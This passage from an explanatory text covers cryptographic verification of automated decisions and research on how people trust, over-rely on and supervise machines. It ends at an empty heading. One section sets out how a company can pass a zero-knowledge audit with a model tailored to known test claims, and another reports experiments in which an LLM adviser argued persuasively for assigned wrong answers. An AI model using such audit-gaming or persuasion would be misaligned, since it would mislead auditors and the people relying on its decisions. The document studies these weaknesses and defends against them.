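Suppose one region has five entrants and two visas. The rule multiplies each entry number by the seed, divides by 11, and awards the visas to the two entrants with the lowest remainders. (A real lottery would use a cryptographic function instead.) Leila has entry number 4.

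Before anyone enters, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret number from 1 to 10, in this case 6. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to the full numbered list of entries. It must do this before anyone knows the seed, or it could rearrange the list to give its friends the winning numbers.

**Draw.** Independent organisations pick another number from 1 to 10 in a public ceremony and get 3. The department then opens its commitment to reveal the 6. Their product, 18, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so the seed is 7. As long as either party chose at random, without knowing the other's number, every seed from 1 to 10 was equally likely.

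The department runs the program. Entries 1 to 5 get remainders of 7, 3, 10, 6 and 2, so entries 5 and 2 win. The department publishes this result with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program produced it from the committed list and the seed.

Leila can work out her own remainder of 6. She can't see the list, but her computer can verify the proof and confirm that it refers to the program the department committed to before she entered. A journalist or an official in her own country can do the same. If she still has doubts, a court can order the department to open the commitments.

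The department can no longer rerun the draw until it likes the result, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it could still add invented entrants to the list and give their winning places to whomever it chose. If it added five invented entrants to the five real ones, one of the two visas would on average go to an invented entrant. Researchers in secure electronic voting have methods for proving that nobody has padded a list this way, though these methods are not simple to apply.

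The proof alone would not have prevented the 2011 failure either. The department could have committed to its faulty program and then truthfully proved that this program produced the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to confirm that the committed code implements the statute. Formal verification could help, for example by proving that the order of entry has no effect.

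Designers have to build these methods in from the start. TennCare could not use them now to prove which rule TEDS applied to Michael Hill in 2019, unless it had made commitments at the time.

### Proof that the audited model gave the answer

The same approach can work for a trained model. The heating office would commit to the model's parameters, and each decision would come with a proof that the committed model produced it from the claimant's data. Ana would not see the parameters, which the supplier might want to keep secret, but she would know that the office had not swapped the audited model for a cheaper one.

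In the systems that Sanjaya and colleagues studied, the proof goes backwards through the model's layers, from the answer to the input. Most of the computation in a layer is addition and multiplication, which suits the sumcheck protocol. For other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, the prover shows that its values are consistent with a public table.

Such proofs are very slow to produce. Sanjaya and colleagues tested a leading system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. On a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 GB of memory, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens of text, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine took to generate them. zkGPT got no faster beyond 16 parallel threads because memory access limited its speed. Its memory use peaked at 532 GB for 256 tokens.

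Their own system, zkComposer, splits the model into groups of layers and proves the groups in parallel. Neighbouring proofs share a commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a dishonest prover can't change those numbers. This made proving up to 4.83 times as fast, or up to 6.84 times when they also split the input text. Even if the office got the full 6.84-fold speedup, 147.7 seconds would become about 22, still more than 200 times as long as generating the text.

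Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers. Ansari places the technique among those that need roughly five to ten more years of research. A hardware alternative could be ready in two to three years. It runs the model in an isolated part of a chip, and the chip issues a signed statement of what code is running there. This is cheaper, but users must trust the chip's maker.

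Another way to save money is to prove only a random sample of answers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this option, among others, with full proofs. Suppose an auditor demands proof of a random 1% of the answers, chosen after the provider has given them. If the provider swapped the model in 300 cases, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That might satisfy the auditor, but it offers Ana very little, because if the model was swapped for her decision, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

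Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits on request, which might be enough for a benefits office. Nobody wants to wait two and a half minutes for a few sentences of text, but that is no time at all in an appeal that lasts months. The office would commit to the model and the data when it made each decision, and would produce a proof only if the claimant challenged it. (A larger model would take much longer.)

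### Passing the audit with a bad model

Proof that the audited model gave an answer is little use if the audit was poor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can pass a cryptographic audit with a terrible model. In its example, an insurer saves money by refusing claims. An auditor sends the insurer a set of test claims, the insurer then commits to a model, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms the model's accuracy on those claims.

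The weakness is that the insurer sees the test claims before it commits. It can build training data that contains every test claim with the correct answer, surrounded by nearly identical claims marked "refuse". It can then train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, on this data. The tree gets the test claims right and refuses nearly everything else.

Because the insurer used a standard training method, it could even prove that it had trained the model correctly. Comparing the training data with the test claims may not expose the trick either, because the insurer can add copies of the test claims until standard statistical tests find no difference between the two sets.

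In experiments, Luck and colleagues produced a model that was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. They also produced models that looked almost perfectly fair but treated men and women very differently. They worked mainly with decision trees, though early tests suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too.

They then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the published descriptions left out details needed for a firm judgement but suggested using public datasets, which a company could study in advance. The cryptography in these schemes correctly proves how the model performs on the test claims, but the auditor wants to know how the model will perform on future ones.

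Luck and colleagues fix this by having the insurer commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test claims at random. The insurer then proves how the model performs on those claims. Since the insurer didn't know the test claims when it committed to the model, it could not have tailored the model to them. The test claims are then an ordinary random sample of the claims the model will face, so a model that is wrong 70% of the time will be wrong on about 70% of them.

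An auditor can use a standard formula to choose the number of test claims. With n claims, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). For 10,000 claims and a margin of two percentage points, that is about 0.0007, so an auditor who measures an error rate of 7% can be almost certain that the true rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin to one point with the same certainty would take 40,000 claims.

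The formula holds only if the insurer finalized its model without knowing the test claims. If the insurer has seen them, an auditor may learn nothing about its other decisions, even from a million test claims. An auditor who has shown a company the test claims therefore needs new ones for its next model. This problem is harder to fix for certificates of privacy protection, because they depend on training data that the company chooses.

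Like a clean record, even a good audit gives only an average, which may not hold for a small group like Hill's.

### What a valid proof leaves open

An authority can prove that it applied a bad rule consistently, and secrecy makes the rule harder to challenge. The people Robodebt pursued could eventually find out that the scheme averaged their income. With commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, a department could show every debtor that it had used one fixed rule without telling any of them that the rule involved averaging. An authority could also prove facts about a hidden rule, such as that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. But someone has to think to ask for each fact. Few debtors would have thought to ask whether the department was averaging their income over a year, so someone independent has to read the rule itself.

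A proof can also be valid when the data is wrong. If Ana's employer files her wages twice, the office will commit to an income of 1,560 and correctly prove that this is over the limit. The commitment at least stops the office from quietly changing the figure later. If the office opens the data commitment for Ana alone, she can see the 1,560 and know that the program used it.

Finally, hardly anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof by hand. Leila would run a program that displayed "valid" or "invalid", and she would have to trust its compiler and the people who wrote it. She could choose a verifier that the State Department had no part in making, and a single competent sceptic anywhere in the world could expose an invalid proof. But if she won, her safety might depend on convincing people at home who believed that Washington picked the winners, and they might well believe that it wrote the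 verifier too.

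## How people learn whether to trust a machine

Few automated decisions come with a proof that anyone can check, so most people judge a machine by what they have seen it do, what they know about how it works, and what others have told them. Lee and See built a model of this learning from research on trust between people and on operators of plants, ships and aircraft. More recent experiments suggest that people learn fairly well when somebody tells them afterwards whether the machine was right, and hardly at all otherwise.

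### Performance, process and purpose

In Lee and See's model, people base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. A clerk at the heating office might trust the income check because it has matched her own sums all month (performance), because she knows how it adds up wages (process), or because the manual says it was made for claims like these (purpose).

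People also infer one kind of information from another, which can mislead them. A clerk who sees good results may assume that the method is sound. That assumption would have been wrong for the version of the program that granted Ana's allowance only because the bank's data happened to omit her sister's 100.

Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and ends in faith. Trust in machines can develop in the reverse order, because a new machine has no record to judge but usually comes with a manual. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose trusted it highly from the start.

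People decide whether to trust a machine partly by careful reasoning, but also by its reputation and their feelings about it. They tend to respond more slowly to an alarm that has given false warnings, but in one study, gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this. After computers took over, a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour, sound and smell told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". The new screens may have been more accurate, but the operator no longer had the sensory evidence they knew how to interpret.

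Good learning should produce trust with good calibration, resolution and specificity. Suppose an office has three automated checks that are right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time. A clerk who expects 80%, 78% and 76% is well calibrated on average, but her resolution is poor because she barely distinguishes the best check from the worst. A clerk who expects 78% from the system as a whole lacks functional specificity. One who still expects 95% from the best check a month after a bad update lacks temporal specificity, because his trust hasn't followed the change.

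People can trust each part of a system separately, which is called functional specificity, if they can see which part failed. In simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A claimant who gets a wrong letter cannot see which part of the system failed.

### What people bring with them

A later review also called *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) covered 127 studies from 101 papers and found that trust varies in three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. According to Zhang, culture, age and gender influence it. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the task and the person's workload. Learned trust comes from experience with automation. A clerk who generally likes computers may still distrust the income check on a complicated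 claim, and distrust it more after it gets two such claims wrong.

People who are inclined to trust are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

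The situational layer is less well understood. Pak (2017) points out in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that models of trust often treat context as variation within one domain, such as transport, and do not explain how trust differs between domains. Much of the classic evidence comes from pilots and plant operators, so it may not fully apply to benefit claims.

### The loop and its trap

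Trust affects what people go on to learn about a machine. Operators who trust it use it, see how it performs and adjust their trust, while those who distrust it may not use it at all and so may never find out that it has improved.

Trust takes time to change. Lee and See describe it with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is:

dT/dt = k(C − T)

Here T is the operator's trust, C is the level of trust that the machine's current performance supports, and k sets how fast trust adjusts. After a fault, trust falls most in the first step and by less in each later one. A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on an automatic controller.

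Suppose two operators trust a pump controller at 90 out of 100. A fault cuts its performance to 50, and each day their trust moves 30% of the way toward that level. Their trust falls to 78 after one day and to about 70 after two. Engineers then repair the controller, and its performance returns to 90.

Operators tend to switch to manual control when they have more confidence in themselves than in the machine. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 70 before it is repaired. One rates their own skill at 65, so they keep using the controller, and their trust rises to 76 and then 80 over the next two days. The other rates their own skill at 72 and has already switched the controller off, so they don't see the effect of the repair and their trust stays at 70.

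In a study of a navigation aid, drivers' self-confidence affected how they responded to its errors. The errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers felt able to find their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

Lee and See think trust may have failed to recover fully in experiments after a machine's reliability improved partly because people who had stopped using the machine could not see the improvement. How serious this problem is depends on the machine. Someone running a pump by hand cannot watch its automatic controller at work. But a claims officer who ignores a computer's recommendation can still compare it with the right answer, if someone eventually establishes it.

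The order and type of errors matter as well as their number. A machine that starts out unreliable and improves earns less trust than its later performance deserves. A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant one, because operators can learn to work around a constant error. The loop can also trap people who trust too much, since they check less and may miss the faults that would have changed their minds. (What years of this do to attention and skill is a separate problem.)

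### Learning with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn about an adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

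The adviser was usually a large language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

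The table gives the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI adviser | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI adviser | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI adviser | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI adviser | No | 38% | – | 48% |
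| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants after exclusions. The fifth question in each was one the participant felt unsure about, which helps explain the high figures. People relied less on an adviser with a bad record when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't.

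Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 participants to receive feedback or no feedback. It was a harder test for the adviser because the fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that question. With feedback, 67% of people followed the adviser that had been right four times, and 21% followed the one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 38% followed the adviser that had been right and 48% followed the one that had been wrong.

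The ten-point gap in favour of the worse adviser could easily be chance, as only 97 people were in those two groups. A modest real advantage for the better adviser is also possible. But feedback clearly made a difference, because a good record had a significantly larger effect with feedback than without it.

Participants had good grounds to trust the adviser, but the 67% who followed it gave up a correct answer that they had been nearly certain of, so the figure is not a success for them. They had learned from feedback how good the adviser had been so far, but they could not tell from that feedback that it was wrong this time.

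Other participants in Experiment 3 got only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, 25% followed the hint when its source had always been right, and 6% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People learned from the hint source's record much as they learned from an adviser's. But across all groups, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints only 17%, so a fluent argument increases reliance whether or not the adviser's record justifies it.

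People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2 they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as much on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer on a particular question, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 1, people who received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice. This illustrates why Lee and See kept trust separate from reliance.

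People relied heavily on the AI adviser from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to start out wary and gain trust as it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the adviser at the start of their first conversation had adopted its answer by the end. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Like the operators who had read the manual, these people trusted the machine before they had any evidence about it, and their trust changed mostly in response to bad news.

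### Human advisers and the limits of the experiments

Experiment 4 kept 386 people, recruited online. Some of them acted as advisers, and 263 made the decisions. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. (These figures include conversations in which the two agreed from the start.)

This doesn't show that people trust AI more than a doctor or a caseworker, because the human advisers were ordinary participants. They had to defend an assigned answer to a question such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Even when that answer was true, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. A good record barely helped them, perhaps because a bad explanation undermined a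 correct answer.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university, and nobody earned more for being right.
- Each experiment used a single model, GPT-4.5 in the first three and GPT-5 in the fourth, and five short conversations are not months of use.
- The advisers were under instructions to persuade, including when they were wrong. Advisers that chose their own answers, or made their mistakes by accident, might be more persuasive.
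- Feedback was either immediate and authoritative or completely absent, and Experiment 4 had no group without it.

The ban on looking things up probably increased reliance as well. But an adviser that is always wrong should be the easiest to detect. If people without feedback can't detect one, they are unlikely to notice that a benefits system is wrong in one case in ten.

Real feedback often falls somewhere between the two conditions. Financial or medical advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and other causes may affect the outcome. Feedback in a benefits office is also lopsided, because a claims officer may hear about wrongful refusals when people appeal, but few people appeal against money they shouldn't have received. The officer could therefore learn that the system is too strict without finding out that it is also too generous.

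### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments have results that seem to conflict on whether people want a machine's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

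Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants. In the first, people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had later done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own results, some saw a statistical model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more applicants.

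The model predicted better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a task that involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both the model's results and the human ones, 83% had watched the model do better. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, and the difference was clear in three of the four studies that tested it.

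People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but seeing a human's larger mistakes mostly did not reduce their confidence in the human. This may be partly because they expected too much of the model to begin with. In one study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, when it could rank only 6. They expected to rank 17 perfectly themselves, but would have got about 2.

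Logg and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could revise their guess. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming from other people or from an algorithm that had processed their estimates. They measured its influence as:

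weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who moved from 143 to 153 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Scores were also higher with the algorithm label for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The team asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

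These findings mostly fit together. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. They complain that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed to find.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg's team reused Dietvorst's airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. They chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate 88% of the time, but over their own only 66% of the time. Comparing across their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against somebody else than against themselves. Some apparent aversion to machines is therefore overconfidence in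 one's own judgement.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* repeats a different explanation, that Logg's participants were deciding for other people while those in studies of aversion were deciding for themselves. This fits the matchmaking task but not the others. Participants who guessed a man's weight weren't making a decision for him, and Dietvorst's participants, in a study of aversion, were judging other people's applications.

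Seeing a machine make errors does not always put people off, either. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after it had erred. In Experiment 4 of Jones and colleagues, the AI adviser persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, while the human advisers' figures differed by only six points. People therefore reacted much more strongly to the machine's record, as Dietvorst's results would suggest, but even with a mixed record it persuaded at least as many people as the human advisers did.

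Expertise can make people rely less on advice from any source. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals on four tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and cyber attacks. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

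Later work makes it look even less likely that people share a single attitude to algorithms. *In Praise of Computation*, a survey covering diverse settings, found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, and many did not move at all. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) also describe large differences between consumers, and cite evidence that people prefer human fund managers for investment decisions with a moral side. Control matters too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

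People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues offered either one random person's guess or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, people should have given the single guess about as much weight as their own (0.5) and replaced their own estimate with the algorithm's (a weight of 1). They gave the algorithm more weight than the single guess, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but fell further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm.

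## What happens to people who supervise reliable machines

The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could see an adviser fail four times in about twenty minutes. Someone who supervises a reliable machine may wait weeks for its next mistake and still has to be ready for it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation makes staying ready harder, because the person who must step in gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

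Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, which mostly meant watching the machine and taking control when it failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and leaves it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching, a former expert may handle the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

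Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills operators had learned from manual control, and that the next generation would never learn them.

Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

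Even an alert operator can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because the computer works faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor standard to check it against.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training would have to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

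### One error in a thousand cases

Suppose the heating office's system makes one error in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day. On average, she will encounter an error about once every 20 working days, or 11 times in a working year of 220 days. The errors won't be evenly spaced, so she has a 37% chance of encountering none in any given 20-day period (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about a 5% chance of encountering none in 60 days.

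A reviewer who encounters eleven errors a year has little to learn from. If the errors come in ten equally common kinds, she encounters each kind about once a year, and she learns from it only if she notices it or somebody tells her afterwards. A new reviewer could work for months without seeing what a typical error looks like.

Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of a machine's errors but also wrongly doubts 1% of its correct outputs. If the machine makes one error in every 1,000 cases, then over 1,000 cases she will challenge about ten correct outputs and, on average, 0.8 wrong ones, so only about 7% of her challenges are justified. If she learns the outcome of each challenge, she will find that the machine was nearly always right when they disagreed. She might sensibly decide to challenge it less often, and then she will miss more of its errors.

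A more reliable machine can be the better choice even if its reviewer stops paying attention. If a system errs in 1% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, two errors per 1,000 cases get through. If a system errs in 0.1% of cases and its reviewer has stopped reading, one gets through. But an office that expects the reviewer of the better system to still catch 80% of errors will plan for 0.2 errors per 1,000 cases and get five times as many.

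The office may also be getting very little for the money it spends on checking. If a check costs 20 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, checking every case at this error rate is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 25,000. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 20%, an error would have to cost more than 100,000.

### Complacency and automation bias

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice a machine's failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

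After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so the result is evidence that a steady record reduces attention. This differs slightly from Bainbridge's point, which was about a good record.

When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. No session lasted longer than half an hour, so this is consistent with the half-hour limit. They missed failures when other work competed for their attention, as it does for most people who supervise machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

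Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on both in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that told them when to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

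There were 100 events that could call for a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events on average, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was right on the other 88. Removing it would have prevented the new kinds of error but caused more mistakes in total.

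These students trusted the aid less than it deserved, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it when it was wrong. Students who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of such errors and lead employers to choose the wrong remedy. For example, an employer might respond to these results by teaching staff that the aid is fallible, which these students already believed.

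Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, and then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

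In a further experiment, Skitka found that 48 pairs of students made no fewer errors of either kind than 48 students working alone. However, the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no detectable difference either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. That makes some sense, because people have an occasion to check when they receive a wrong instruction, but not when an instruction is missing.

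### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning (DR), estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The National Transportation Safety Board (1997), the US accident investigator, explained that the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The only signs on the bridge were a brief alarm that nobody noticed and a small "DR" on a display, according to BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*.

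The ship drifted off course for about 33 hours (Lee and See give 24). The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) records that the officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took every position from the GPS. The ship also had Loran-C, an independent system using radio stations on land, which the officers treated as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an error that had reached 17 miles by 22:25.

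In the early evening the chief officer was expecting a buoy that marked the start of the shipping lanes into Boston. A target appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, but he concluded that it was the buoy. When the captain asked whether he had seen the buoy, he replied that the ship had passed it. The captain asked whether he had detected it on radar, and he said yes, but neither of them mentioned that nobody had seen it.

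Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The captain visited the bridge twice during that watch and each time checked the positions on the chart and the map on the radar display, which agreed because both depended on the GPS. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. The second officer again took no action, and the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket. The crew then used the Loran-C to work out where they were.

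Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's poor training and the design of the bridge system. Inattention only partly explains the accident. The captain checked repeatedly, but he checked the GPS against itself, so more checks of that kind would not have revealed the error. The crew also made Skitka's errors of omission even though their own lives were at risk.

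### Do professionals lose their skill?

The Royal Majesty's officers still had the equipment to find their position once they looked. Bainbridge's worry about fading skill is harder to test, because researchers have to measure how people perform without the machine. They have had a chance to do this with endoscopists, in this case doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. One standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

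In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of examinations that endoscopists did without this software at four Polish centres that had introduced it. Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

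If the software caused the whole drop, about six in every 100 patients examined without it had an adenoma that their doctor missed but would previously have found. But the study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for factors including age and sex, and concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

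A Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The team counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm.

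| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved by a statistically significant amount while using the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before.

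Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software for some patients when they examined others without it. Perhaps they had got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and would have lost the habit once they stopped using it altogether. If so, the Polish result reflects a lapse of attention, which could pass much more quickly than a loss of skill.

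The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the matter, though. The software made no detectable difference to the experienced endoscopists even while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in how often endoscopists found small ones.

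Learning with the software may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with it later performed better on some quality measures, though the study included only six endoscopists. Bainbridge's operators had stopped controlling the plant altogether, while an endoscopist with this software still steers the camera and inspects the bowel in every examination. A claims officer who used to work out awards and now only approves them is more like the operators, and probably stands to lose more skill than the endoscopist.

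### What a human reviewer adds

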